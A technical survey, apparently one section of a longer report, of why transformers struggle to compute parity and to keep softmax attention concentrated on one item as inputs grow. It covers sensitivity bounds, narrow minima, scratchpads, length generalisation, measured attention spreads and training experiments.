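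Parity can be written as one majority nested inside another. A string has an odd number of 1s exactly when, for more than half of its 1s, more than half of all the 1s lie at or before that position. With three 1s, the condition holds at the second and third, which is more than half of them, so the number is odd. With four, it holds at the third and fourth, which is only half, so the number is even. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers easily learn majority and comparisons of position, the ingredients of this rule, but struggle to combine them. Each majority contributes a factor of √*n* to the sensitivity, giving *n* in total. This fits the theorem of Kozachinskiy and colleagues that the sensitivity of a single layer cannot get much beyond √*n*.

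### Why a small change in the weights ruins a sensitive transformer

The first step of the argument is to bound how much the bits of a typical string influence one head in the first layer. An item's score there is the sum of a part that depends on its position and a part that depends on its bit. Rank the positions by the first part, from highest to lowest. The position ranked 100th has 99 above it, and on a random string at least a quarter of those almost certainly hold the bit that scores higher. Those items score at least as high as the 100th, so its weight is at most about 4/100. Adding up 4/*q* over all ranks *q* gives a bound of order log *n* on the combined effect of all *n* bits on the head's weights. Unlike Hahn's bound from 2019, this one holds however large the first layer's scores are, but it can fail on rare strings such as one made up entirely of 0s.

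The rest of the network has to amplify these small effects, and it can do so with large weights or with layer normalisation, which enlarges a vector whose entries are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin take the largest enlargement in each layer, add 1 for technical reasons, and multiply the results across layers. Calling this product the gain, they prove that

*C* × average(gain²) ≥ as(*f*) / √(*n* log *n*) − *H*/*n*,

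where *H* is the number of heads per layer and *C* depends on the size of the weights. The term *H*/*n* is negligible for long strings.

| Function | as(*f*)/√(*n* log *n*) at 1,000 bits | At 1,000,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 12 | 269 |
| Majority | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| First bit | 0.012 | 0.0003 |

If the weights stay fixed, a network needs more gain to compute parity on longer strings, but not to compute majority or report the first bit. With ε = 0.00001, the gain of one layer cannot exceed 317, so the network cannot compute parity beyond some length.

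Random changes to the weights easily destroy a large gain. The gain requires the entries of a vector to be almost equal just before the normalisation, and a random change in the weights shifts that vector in a random direction. The gain survives only if the shifted vector lands within a tiny distance *r* of having all its entries equal. For a vector with *d* entries, the chance of this is proportional to *r* to the power *d* − 1, so with 128 entries, halving *r* divides the chance by 2¹²⁷. The proof sums these chances over all positions, for the string and every string one flip away from it. The total still becomes negligible if *d* is more than 12 times the number of layers. Real models easily satisfy this condition. Hahn and Rofin give the example of a LLaMA model with 4,096 entries and 32 layers.

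Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network illustrates this sensitivity. Its last step normalises a vector containing *s* and −*s*, where *s* is positive for odd strings and negative for even ones. If a slightly wrong constant adds 0.001 to the first entry, subtracting the mean leaves *s* + 0.0005 and its negative. For strings of 5 bits, *s* is ±0.042, so the error doesn't change the signs. For 99 bits, *s* is ±0.00015, so each entry has the same sign whether the string is odd or even, and the network always answers "odd". The network starts to fail at about 55 bits with this error, and at about 175 bits with an error ten times smaller.

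A network that loses its sensitivity also loses parity. Any function *f* of *n* bits is a weighted sum of parities, one for each subset of the bits. If *f* outputs +1 or −1, the squares of these weights add up to 1, and its average sensitivity, as(*f*), is the sum of each squared weight times the size of its subset. The squared weight on the parity of all *n* bits is therefore at most as(*f*)/*n*. For example, a function of 1,000 bits with an average sensitivity of 25, the same as majority's, has a weight of at most 0.16 on the parity of all its bits, so it agrees with parity on at most 58% of strings. When the changed network's average sensitivity grows more slowly than *n*, its agreement with parity approaches one half as *n* grows.

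Hahn and Rofin measure the damage by the average squared change in the output after a random change of a given size in the weights. They call this "sharpness", but this report calls it perturbation error to avoid confusion with sharp functions. If a network answers with +1 or −1, then for weight changes of any size, however small, its perturbation error on long enough strings is at least as(*f*)/*n*, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with *d*. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that always answers 0, halfway between odd and even. For majority, as(*f*)/*n* goes to zero, so the bound vanishes as strings get longer.

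This explains why a network that has learned parity on short strings fails on longer ones. Even if some setting of the weights works at every length, training has to find it exactly, because the slightest deviation makes the network fail at some length. Such settings are also hard to find from a random start because they occupy very little of the weight space. However, the theorem describes the loss landscape, not how gradient descent moves through it. It covers only transformers without masking, and it gives no length at which the failure must begin.

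### Narrow minima in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin tested whether the effect appears at lengths they could train on, using transformers with two layers, two heads and 128-dimensional vectors. They trained each network on random strings of one fixed length, from 4 to 30 bits, to compute parity, majority, the first bit or the average of the bits. For each function and length, they trained ten networks from different random starts and discarded those that did not fit the function. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights and measured the perturbation error.

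| Function | Rise in perturbation error per extra bit | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| Majority | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| First bit | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| Average of the bits | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

For parity, the perturbation error was already close to its theoretical limit of 1 at about 30 bits, and rose 28 times faster than for majority. At lengths from 5 to 20 bits, parity networks also needed larger weights or more gain as the strings got longer. The other functions showed no such trend.

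Another experiment tracked networks as they learned parity on 25 bits. Averaged over 39 successful runs, the perturbation error jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Most of these networks were trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. After the jump, the weights shrank and the gain rose exponentially to compensate. The perturbation error fell somewhat with more training, but after 100,000 steps it was still much higher than for the less sensitive functions.

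These networks did learn parity, so training can find narrow minima on short strings. The experiment leaves out the failed runs, so it gives little evidence of how often training fails. Altabaa and colleagues found that failures can start much earlier with other training set-ups. Of the seven theories they tested, they consider sensitivity the closest to the real cause.

Transformers also tend toward low-sensitivity functions when they fill in gaps in their data. Hahn and Rofin took random functions of 10 bits and trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Across all 1,024 strings, the networks' answers had lower average sensitivity than the true functions, and smaller training sets lowered it further. New networks trained on those answers had a lower perturbation error than networks trained on the true functions, so the original training had settled on functions with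 wider minima.

### Average sensitivity is not the whole story

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* replaces the average with a count of the strings on which no single flip changes the answer. Its result applies to networks that use layer normalisation without ε and answer with at least a fixed confidence at every length. With probability 1, a transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *D* entries and randomly chosen weights has at least *n* to the power (*D* − 1)/(2*L*) − 5 such strings at every sufficiently large length *n*. Parity has none, because every flip changes the answer. The weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore occupy zero volume, so random initialisation almost surely doesn't produce them.

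This theorem is stronger than the claim that parity's minima are narrow, but it also covers functions that transformers learn easily. Reporting the first bit has an average sensitivity of only 1, yet it has no insensitive strings, since flipping the first bit always changes the answer. The theorem puts it in the same class as parity, as it does the parity of any fixed set of bits. Networks in the paper's experiments nevertheless learned the first bit reliably at moderate lengths, while those trained on parity never reached the right pattern of sensitivities. Majority is insensitive on most strings, so the theorem does not rule out solutions with positive volume, and the paper conjectures that majority has them.

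The mismatch arises because the theorem applies only to very long strings. With two layers and 128 entries, it cannot apply below about 200 bits, because the number of insensitive strings it guarantees would exceed the total number of strings. Average sensitivity is more useful at practical lengths because it separates functions whose solutions quickly become fragile from those that fail only eventually.

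### How a scratchpad lowers the sensitivity

A model with a scratchpad can solve parity by writing the parity of the bits so far after each bit. For the string 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last number is the answer. Each entry is the exclusive or of the previous entry and the next bit, so it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This turns one function with an average sensitivity of *n* into *n* functions that each depend on only two bits and have a sensitivity of 2, however long the string is.

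Hahn and Rofin prove the same for every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol, so the sensitivity of each step does not grow with the length of the input. In that case, their theorem on narrow minima sets no lower limit on the perturbation error. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer with vectors of only 32 entries to write out the running parity. Its perturbation error stayed low at around 300 bits and hardly rose with length. They could not feasibly train a comparable network to compute parity in a single pass at such lengths.

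Theories of expressivity do not explain this benefit, because a transformer can already express parity in a single pass. Hahn and Rofin speculate that the limit applies to any differentiable computation that runs in parallel with a fixed number of layers, and that removing it requires a number of steps that grows with the input.

Even with a scratchpad, the model has a selection problem at each step, because it must pick out the right bit and the latest result from a growing list. One wrong entry also flips all the later ones until another error flips them back. If each step fails independently one time in 1,000, the final answer for 1,000 bits is right only 57% of the time.

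### Parity over an unknown subset of bits

Training is also hard when the answer is the parity of *k* bits out of *n* and the learner does not know which *k*. The parities of two different subsets are uncorrelated on random strings, even if the subsets share all but one of their bits. If we write bits as +1 and −1, the parity of a subset is the product of its bits. Multiplying the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 by the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4 leaves the product of bits 3 and 4, which is +1 as often as −1. A guess that gets all but one of the *k* positions right therefore scores no better than one that gets none right, so the scores of wrong guesses do not help the learner find the right subset.

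The same property limits what gradients can reveal. Let *f* be the network's output, *w* one of its weights, and χ the parity of the hidden subset. If the loss is the average of (*f* − χ)² over random strings, its derivative with respect to *w* is

2 × average(*f* · ∂*f*/∂*w*) − 2 × average(χ · ∂*f*/∂*w*).

Only the second part depends on the hidden subset, and it measures how strongly ∂*f*/∂*w* correlates with χ. The squares of these correlations over all subsets add up to the average of (∂*f*/∂*w*)². If there are *M* possible subsets, the typical squared correlation is at most 1/*M* of that total.

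For example, there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 bits out of 50, so the part of the gradient that depends on the right subset is typically no more than 1/100,000 of the size of ∂*f*/∂*w*. Random variation between batches of training strings hides a signal this small until a batch contains around 10 billion strings. The task is far easier when few bits are relevant, but the number of possible subsets still grows with the length of the string, from 56 for three bits out of 8 to 41,664 for three out of 64.

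The number of possibilities grows with *n* while the average sensitivity stays at *k*, so the gradient argument implies that parity gets harder to learn as *n* grows, which sensitivity alone does not. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learned the parity of a few hidden positions on short inputs, but at each length of 64 or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded.

This argument does not by itself explain failure on the parity of all bits. Only one subset contains every bit, so the learner does not have to search for the right one. A bound on the typical correlation over billions of subsets also does not limit the correlation with one particular subset, which a network's design may favour. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks, which read one bit at a time and update a memory, easily learn full parity by gradient descent and generalise to longer strings. The obstacle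 must therefore come from the transformer. Transformers with random weights compute functions of low average sensitivity, even lower than those of recurrent networks, so they start out almost uncorrelated with full parity.

### Which tasks extend to longer strings

Hahn and Rofin's theorem explains why parity fails on longer strings, but not which tasks succeed. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* answers this for an idealised learner that does not use gradient descent. For each *n*, the learner sees the correct answers for every input up to length *n*/2 and chooses a transformer that matches them all and is almost as simple as possible. Complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights, and how strongly distant positions attend to each other based on position alone. The test is whether the chosen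 transformer is also right on inputs up to length *n*.

The answer depends on the limit transformer, the paper's term for a single transformer that works at every input length. Its width and precision are fixed. It can use positions only through encodings that repeat after a fixed number of positions and through an optional term in its attention scores, which depends only on the distance between two positions and is zero beyond a fixed distance. It also multiplies its scores by the logarithm of the input length, so it can still select single items as the input grows.

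The main theorem is that a limit transformer can compute a task if and only if the idealised learner eventually gets all lengths up to *n* right while the complexity of its choices stays bounded. Bounded complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one fails at some length, and the learner rules it out once its training inputs are long enough, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

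Every program in C-RASP, the counting language from the previous section, converts into a limit transformer, even if it uses the extra positional operations. Parity has no such program, so this result does not cover it, but that does not prove that no limit transformer computes parity. The paper's general test rules out limit transformers for copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers, because the second half of the input needs too much information from the first. The test does not rule out parity, because the second half needs only one bit, the parity of the first half.

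In the paper's experiments, the theory still predicted success and failure well. Networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols also worked at lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 of 17 simple languages for which the paper gives a C-RASP program, and failed on the languages for which it proves that none exists. One of the successes, recognising strings of a single repeated letter with even length, resembles parity, but a network can get the answer from the position of the last letter without counting.

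The theorem does not specify how long the training strings must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, give upper bounds. Suppose two one-layer limit transformers agree to within an error *e* on all inputs up to length *N*. They then agree to within a constant multiple of *e* at every length, provided that *N* is of the order of the larger of

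2^(*p*/*g*) and *B*² *P*⁷ *V*⁶ *D*² / *e*².

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, *g* the smallest gap between a top score and a lower one, *B* a measure of weight size, *P* the period of the position encodings, *V* the number of different symbols, and *D* the distance over which positions can affect scores directly. Halving the error multiplies the second quantity by 4, and doubling *P* multiplies it by 128. For certain two-layer limit transformers, the bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

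Izzo and colleagues tested the one-layer result on a task whose answer is sin(*ω*(*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of 0s and 1s. The networks' error levelled off as the test inputs got longer. It levelled off at a lower value when the training inputs were longer and at a higher value when *ω* was larger. A larger *ω* makes the answer more sensitive to the proportion of 1s. They did not test parity, which differs from their task because it switches every time the number of 1s changes by one. As a function of the proportion of 1s, parity therefore oscillates faster as inputs get longer, so no fixed *ω* or fixed size of weights works for all lengths.

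The method of proof also fails for parity. To show that two transformers agree on a long input, Izzo and colleagues construct a short input on which both behave almost as they do on the long one. The short input has nearly the same proportions of symbols among the items that receive attention, but these proportions don't determine parity. A string of 1,000 bits with 500 ones and a string of 10 bits with 5 ones have the same proportion of ones, but the first has even parity and the second has odd parity.

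## Proofs that softmax cannot keep selecting one item as inputs are added

Hahn's bound on parity depends on the fact that, when scores are bounded, no input can get more than a share of order 1/*n* of the weight. So if a head has to select one item, the right item's weight shrinks toward zero as inputs are added. Veličković and colleagues made this precise and proved that it leads to wrong answers when the task is to find the maximum.

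### Why every weight shrinks

Suppose a head's scores always lie between a lowest value *L* and a highest value *H*. Their difference, *S* = *H* − *L*, is the largest possible score spread. The numerator of a softmax weight is at most exp(*H*/*T*), and each of the *n* terms in its denominator is at least exp(*L*/*T*). The weight is therefore at most exp(*H*/*T*) / (*n* exp(*L*/*T*)). The lower limit follows in the same way, with *H* and *L* swapped, so every weight satisfies

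exp(−*S*/*T*) / *n* ≤ weight ≤ exp(*S*/*T*) / *n*.

This decay comes from dividing by a sum to which every item contributes, not from the exponential. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* that the weights still shrink like 1/*n* if we replace the exponential with any smooth positive function that does not depend on the number of items. On a bounded range, such a function has a smallest value above zero and a largest value, which replace exp(*L*/*T*) and exp(*H*/*T*) in the proof. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) points out that adding any item to a softmax strictly lowers every existing weight, whereas rules that can give an item a weight of exactly zero avoid this.

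### Why a transformer's scores stay within a fixed range

The lemma would be of little use if scores could grow freely with the length of the input. Veličković and colleagues prove that they cannot in a transformer that reads tokens from a finite vocabulary. The argument follows the vectors through the network:

1. A finite vocabulary has finitely many input vectors, so they all lie within some fixed distance of zero.
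2. A feedforward network is continuous, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region to another closed, bounded region.
3. An attention head returns a weighted average of value vectors. An average cannot lie outside the region that its inputs span, however many inputs there are.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 for every layer gives a region whose size depends on the weights and the number of layers, but not on *n*. Queries and keys therefore have limited length, and so their dot products have limits too.

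So for any threshold ε, every weight in a head that attends to the whole input falls below ε once *n* exceeds exp(*S*/*T*)/ε.

The proof depends more on bounded inputs than on a finite vocabulary. Most current language models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) notes that because rotation doesn't change a vector's length, scores remain bounded and attention still disperses.

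The theorem does not apply to a position term that grows without limit. Suppose a head subtracts 2 ln(1 + *d*) from the score of an item *d* places back. If the items are otherwise equal, their unnormalised weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum is less than 1.65 at any length, so the nearest item always keeps more than 60% of the weight. This helps a head that looks for recent items, but not one that must find the maximum wherever it is. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* lists other ways to keep attention sharp, such as lowering the temperature as the input grows, rounding, and layer normalisation without ε, each of which breaks an assumption of the proof.

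### Two inputs that the network must eventually confuse

The answer could still be right when the weights are small, since the feedforward network after the head might amplify what remains. Veličković and colleagues rule this out using two inputs for the task of reporting the highest value in a set. One input, {*a*, *b*, ..., *b*}, contains a single *a* and *n* − 1 copies of a lower value *b*, and the other contains only copies of *b*.

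Let *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) be the value vectors of the two kinds of item, and *w* the weight on *a*. For the first input, the head returns *w* *f*(*a*) + (1 − *w*) *f*(*b*). For the second, it returns *f*(*b*), whatever the weights are. As *n* grows, *w* goes to zero and the first output approaches the second. The network that reads the output is continuous, so beyond some length it gives both inputs the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

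How soon this happens depends on the smallest *w* at which the network still answers "*a*". The table shows the most favourable case, in which *a* has the highest possible score and every *b* has the lowest, with a spread of 5.69 and a temperature of 1.

| Smallest weight that still gives the answer "*a*" | Longest input answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 296 |
| 0.1 | 2,664 |
| 0.01 | 29,294 |

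A steeper feedforward network can extend the range, as it can for parity, but reducing the threshold tenfold allows only about ten times as many items. Veličković and colleagues point out that the error still occurs if *a* loses weight more slowly than the other items do, for example like (log *n*)/*n*, because its weight only has to approach zero eventually.

The proof assumes that the network does not give "*a*" and "*b*" exactly equal scores when the head returns *f*(*b*). Without this assumption, an arbitrarily small trace of *a* could determine which answer the network gives. Chiang and Cholak's parity network relies on this kind of tie, since its output approaches the point where "odd" and "even" are equally likely without crossing it. Veličković and colleagues consider such ties rare in trained networks because rounding errors break them.

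The argument for deeper networks is a sketch rather than a full proof. If positions cannot carry their own vectors from one layer to the next, then once all heads in a layer have dispersed, every position receives the same average. All scores in the next layer are then equal, so their spread is zero and that layer can only average again. Real transformers add each head's output to the position's old vector, which preserves the differences between positions and lets later layers enlarge the spread again. In text-generating models, early positions also attend to only a few items, so their attention can remain sharp. The theorem still applies to the last position, which attends to everything, but the length at which one layer disperses no longer determines when the next one will.

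### How far ahead the right item must be

The lemma gives an upper limit on every weight. For selection, we can also calculate the margin that a head needs. Suppose the right item leads *n* − 1 tied rivals by a margin *m*. Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by the winner's term gives the winner's weight,

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*n* − 1) exp(−*m*/*T*)).

Solving for the margin shows that the winner keeps at least a weight *p* only if

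*m*/*T* ≥ ln((*n* − 1) *p* / (1 − *p*)).

| Number of items | Margin for 50% of the weight | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 4,096 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of items adds 2.3 to the required margin. The margin cannot exceed the spread, so a head with a spread below 10.5 cannot give one item 90% of the weight among 4,096 items, even if it ranks them correctly.

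Tied rivals are the worst case for a given margin, because any rival that falls further behind gets less weight. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves that the right item's lead must still grow like ln *n* when the irrelevant items' scores are independent samples from one distribution and the exponential of a score has a finite average. For example, if that distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lead over the average rival has to be 0.5 higher than in the table.

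The law also shows how to make soft attention accurate enough. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, rescales the query to make the margin ln(8*n*). The other items then get less than one eighth of the total weight, so a feedforward network can round a yes-or-no output to exactly 0 or 1.

### Rivals that move closer as the list grows

A margin that grows like ln *n* is enough for softmax to keep selecting the highest-scoring item if every other item stays a fixed distance behind it. In maximum retrieval, the other items can get closer to the highest score. If *n* items have different scores within a fixed range, some neighbouring scores must get closer together as *n* increases.

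If the scores are evenly spaced, each item gets a fixed fraction of the weight of the one above it, and the top item gets 90% of the weight only if neighbouring scores are at least ln 10, or about 2.3, apart. The highest and lowest scores must then differ by at least 2.3(*n* − 1), which is about 35 for 16 items and 9,400 for 4,096. Because this difference grows linearly with the number of items, selecting the top item is far harder here than when all the other items have identical scores.

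*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives how much a network must multiply its scores for softmax to keep selecting one item. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of items, including the top one, that score within *t* of the top score. The critical scale is the largest value of ln *N*(*t*) / *t*. The top item gets nearly all the weight if the network multiplies its scores by much more than this, but the two highest weights become indistinguishable if it multiplies them by much less. When all rivals among *n* items are one point behind, the scale is ln *n*. When 100 rivals are one point behind and the rest of a million items are ten points behind, the close rivals set the scale at ln 101, or 4.6, because the ratio at ten points is only 1.4.

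Other assumptions about scores give other growth rates:

- **Normally distributed scores.** The critical multiplier grows like the square root of ln *n*. The highest of *n* random scores itself moves further from the average at that rate, so it supplies part of the lead.
- **Keys scattered at random over a sphere.** *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds that the multiplier must grow like *n* to the power 2/(*d* − 1), where *d* is the number of dimensions, because random keys fall ever closer to the query. In three dimensions this is proportional to *n*. In 129 dimensions it rises by only 24% between one item and a million.
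- **Positions encoded by a single rotation.** A head that must tell *n* positions apart can space them at most 2π/*n* around the circle, so the nearest rival trails by only about 20/*n*² of the top score. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) proves limits on the margin of rotary heads and describes dispersion as a separate obstacle that applies whatever the margin is.

Measurements on language models also do not fit a universal ln *n* growth rate. Hayase and Karakida tested Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its 8,192-token training window. The model predicted these texts best when its score multiplier grew like ln *n* raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a GPT model with 124 million parameters that learned a separate multiplier for each length, the power was 0.4 to 0.5. These figures average over many heads with different functions, so they do not show how fast the multiplier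 must grow in a head that selects a maximum.

The multiplier can also be too high. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple case in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, where each item scores 1 against itself and a lower number ρ against every other item. They multiply all scores by γ ln *n*. If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), attention becomes an almost even average on long inputs, and if it is above, each item attends only to itself and the layer stops combining information. For ρ = 0.5, the change happens at γ = 2. This agrees with the margin formula, since the margin is (1 − ρ)γ ln *n* and must exceed ln *n*.

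### The spreads of Gemma's heads

The theorem guarantees that the spread has a bound, but not that the bound is small. A bound set only by the largest number a computer can store would be too large for the lemma to be meaningful. Veličković and colleagues therefore measured the spread in Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open language models from Google, by giving them a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over all heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. The table applies the margin formula to these averages at a temperature of 1, again assuming that one item has the top score and all the others have the bottom score.

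| Head | Spread | Most weight for one token among 4,000 | Most items among which one can hold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, smallest | 2.28 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 6.9% | 33 |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 7.8% | 38 |
| Gemma 2B, largest | 14.78 | 99.8% | about 290,000 |
| Gemma 7B, largest | 32.74 | over 99.9% | about 18 trillion |

A head with the average spread cannot concentrate on one token in a file of this size. But the average includes heads that don't need to select anything, such as one in Gemma 7B whose spread is only 0.09, so it averages its inputs almost exactly. The spread on one code file also doesn't show how large it would be on a list of numbers where the model has to find the maximum.

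Mathematically, every such head must disperse, but the largest spreads weaken the claim that dispersion is inevitable in practice. At a spread of 30, one item can still hold 90% of the weight among more than a trillion, and no model reads inputs that long. Similarly, *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) says its own version of the lemma is not a theorem about the scores of all trained transformers. That version applies when the gap between relevant and irrelevant items does not grow with the number of irrelevant ones.

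Some trained heads stay concentrated as the context grows. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, measured the effective length of heads in Llama-3-8B, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals 1 if one token has all the weight and *n* if all *n* tokens have equal weight. One head in layer 29 kept an effective length of 1 to 2 at every context length they measured, while that of a head in layer 0 grew roughly in proportion to the context and reached a few hundred tokens. The layer 29 head shows that attention need not disperse at practical lengths, though it may not be choosing the right token, since a head can also have an effective length near 1 by putting its weight on the same uninformative token every time. Whether a head stays concentrated at these lengths depends on how large a margin training produces.

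### What limits the spread during training

Let **Q** be the matrix that turns a vector *y* into the query, and **K** the matrix that turns an item's vector *xᵢ* into its key. Their dot product, the score, cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, and a matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than its largest singular value, σ. Every score therefore lies between plus and minus σ(**Q**) σ(**K**) ‖*y*‖ ‖*xᵢ*‖. Veličković and colleagues conclude that

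spread ≤ 2 σ(**Q**) σ(**K**) ‖*y*‖ max ‖*xᵢ*‖.

Layer normalisation just before the head limits the lengths of *y* and *xᵢ*, so the spread can be large only if the matrices are large. In ten training runs on finding the maximum, the spread and the bound both rose throughout, even though training penalised large weights.

The matrices would not have to grow much. Scores are proportional to both **Q** and **K**, so making each matrix 1.8 times larger multiplies every score by about 3.3. This raises the margin from 4.9, enough to give the top item 90% of the weight among 16 items, to 16.0, enough to do the same among a million. The obstacle is that training on short lists does little to make the matrices grow.

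The derivative of an item's weight *p* with respect to its own score is *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*, which vanishes as *p* approaches 1. In the simplest case, gradient descent directly adjusts the margin over 15 tied rivals to reduce −ln *p* at a temperature of 1, and the margin grows at the rate 1 − *p*. Starting from zero, it reaches 4.9 after 14 units of training time, 10.5 after about 2,500 and 16.0 after about 600,000. To be sharp on *n* items after training on 16, the head must train for a time roughly proportional to *n*. Optimisers that enlarge small gradients can speed up the margin's growth, while penalties on large weights can stop it. Veličković and colleagues suggest vanishing derivatives as one reason why the spreads in trained models stay moderate, and label noise as another, because extreme confidence produces a large loss when a label is wrong.

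Scaling up the scores also magnifies ranking mistakes, because a head that gives the wrong item the top score then puts even more weight on it. When two items are tied, raising one score by 0.1 moves that item's weight from 50% to 52% at a temperature of 1, but to 73% at a temperature of 0.1. Mudarisov and colleagues measured this sensitivity in GPT-2, an older language model, by adding small changes to the scores. Below a temperature *T* of 0.1, the largest response across its 144 heads grew in proportion to 1/*T*.

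Recent theoretical work nevertheless finds that training favours concentrated attention weights. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) study a reduced model of one head, in which gradient descent with infinitely small steps trains a matrix of value vectors and a list of scores together. Many settings solve the task equally well, including some with even weights, but with the logistic loss, used for classification, the weights converge to 1 for one item and 0 for all others.

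An item's score rises if its value vector points closer to the desired answer than the weighted average does. An item with more weight also gets a larger share of the updates to its value vector, so a small early advantage keeps growing. The proof guarantees only that the ratio of a losing weight to the winning one is at most 1/(1 + *c* log *t*), where *t* is training time and *c* is a constant, and this bound falls very slowly. For regression with squared-error loss, the tendency to concentrate weight on one item fades before the weights reach 0 and 1.

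Varre and colleagues also compared two language models with 7 billion parameters each and matching training set-ups. One used softmax, and the other used a sigmoid rule that weighs each item separately, without dividing by a sum. The softmax heads put much more of their weight on the top-scoring token. This helps explain why trained heads often look like selectors, but it doesn't show what they do on longer inputs. The reduced model has a fixed set of items whose scores can change independently, and its proof assumes that the gradient always points along the target direction. In a real transformer, a new item is scored by matrices the network has already learned, and the margin over it may be far smaller.

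### How many tokens one head can keep apart

A head may also have to select several tokens at once. Mudarisov and colleagues ask how many of the *N* tokens with the highest weights remain distinguishable. They multiply each token's vector by its weight and add up the weighted vectors of the selected tokens. A selected token counts as distinguishable if its weighted vector lies within a radius *r* of that sum, where *r* is small enough to exclude every unselected token.

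The paper's theorem bounds the expected share of distinguishable tokens from above and below, assuming that the token vectors are spread evenly over a sphere and no two are too close together. The bounds depend on the radius, the weights and the minimum distance between tokens. When GPT-2 was run on *War and Peace*, the share fell until *N* reached about 16 and then levelled off between 70% and 85%. The figure of about 80%, which the paper calls a geometric limit, comes from these measurements and does not follow from the theorem alone. If different heads missed tokens independently, three heads would cover 99% of the selected tokens.

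They also measured the total distance between the selected sum and the tokens outside the selection. At 1,024 tokens, the distances were statistically indistinguishable from those expected for a random selection once the top 6%, about 60 tokens, were selected. This is weaker evidence of a fixed capacity, because the distance must fall to zero as *N* approaches the full length and no tokens remain outside. Whether the test detects a difference also depends on how much data it has. The result fits the view that a head separates a small group from a long input better than a large one, but it does not measure how well a head can find a single maximum.

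### When one very large score takes all the weight

The opposite failure, saturation, occurs when a score far outside the usual range takes nearly all the weight from items that matter. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small transformers to decide whether every number in a sequence was positive. The training sequences had 11 to 40 entries, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The networks also worked on much longer sequences if the numbers were of the same size. When a sequence contained the value 70, however, almost all the attention weight went to that entry, and the network classified the sequence as all positive.

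The networks received each number as a vector whose length grew with the number's size, so an unusually large number could produce an unusually large score. This made the inputs unbounded, so the theorem about finite vocabularies did not apply. Naim and colleagues also checked that the networks could classify individual numbers in such sequences as positive or negative. The necessary information was therefore present, but attention did not use it.

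They suggest that a lead of about 4 is enough for one item to dominate, but by the margin formula the lead needed grows with the number of items. If the other items are tied, a lead of 4 gives the top item 86% of the weight among 10 items, 58% among 40 and 22% among 200. This applies to an outlier as well as to the correct maximum.

A softmax head could still solve this task. If it gave negative numbers the highest scores, it would find any counterexample, even with a 70 elsewhere in the sequence. The networks had instead learned scores that increased with magnitude, which worked on the training distribution. Saturation is more serious for tasks that need an average over all items, such as counting, because a single dominant input leaves the others with almost no weight. Naim and colleagues tried higher temperatures and several replacements for softmax, but none was consistently better than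 softmax on their tasks.

Language models read a number as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a large number need not produce a large score. When Naim and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B on the task, it handled sequences with large numbers but failed on sequences longer than those in its training. Without fine-tuning, it failed on both.

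## Experiments that train small transformers on parity

Theory predicts that training fails on parity once strings are long enough, but it doesn't specify the length. In experiments Altabaa and colleagues published in October 2026, small transformers failed at eight bits. Earlier networks had learned parity on strings of 20 or 30 bits, so how a network is trained matters as well as string length.

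### Failing to memorise 256 strings

Altabaa and colleagues trained the same network design on every task, with four layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 256 entries. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. For parity, each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the loss covered only the answer at the last position.

Each network was trained on inputs of a single length, from 8 to 256 bits. The training sets held between 256 and 65,536 examples, and each combination of input length and training set size had five runs with different random starts. Every run made 2,048 weight updates with 256 examples each, so examples in smaller training sets were repeated more often.

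To compare tasks, Altabaa and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0% and a perfect network scores 100%. They counted a task as solved at a given size if at least one run scored 90% or more on new examples. For parity, this means getting at least 95% of the answers right.

The networks did not come close to learning parity, even at 8 bits. With 65,536 training examples, accuracy on a sample of the training data ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% across the five runs.

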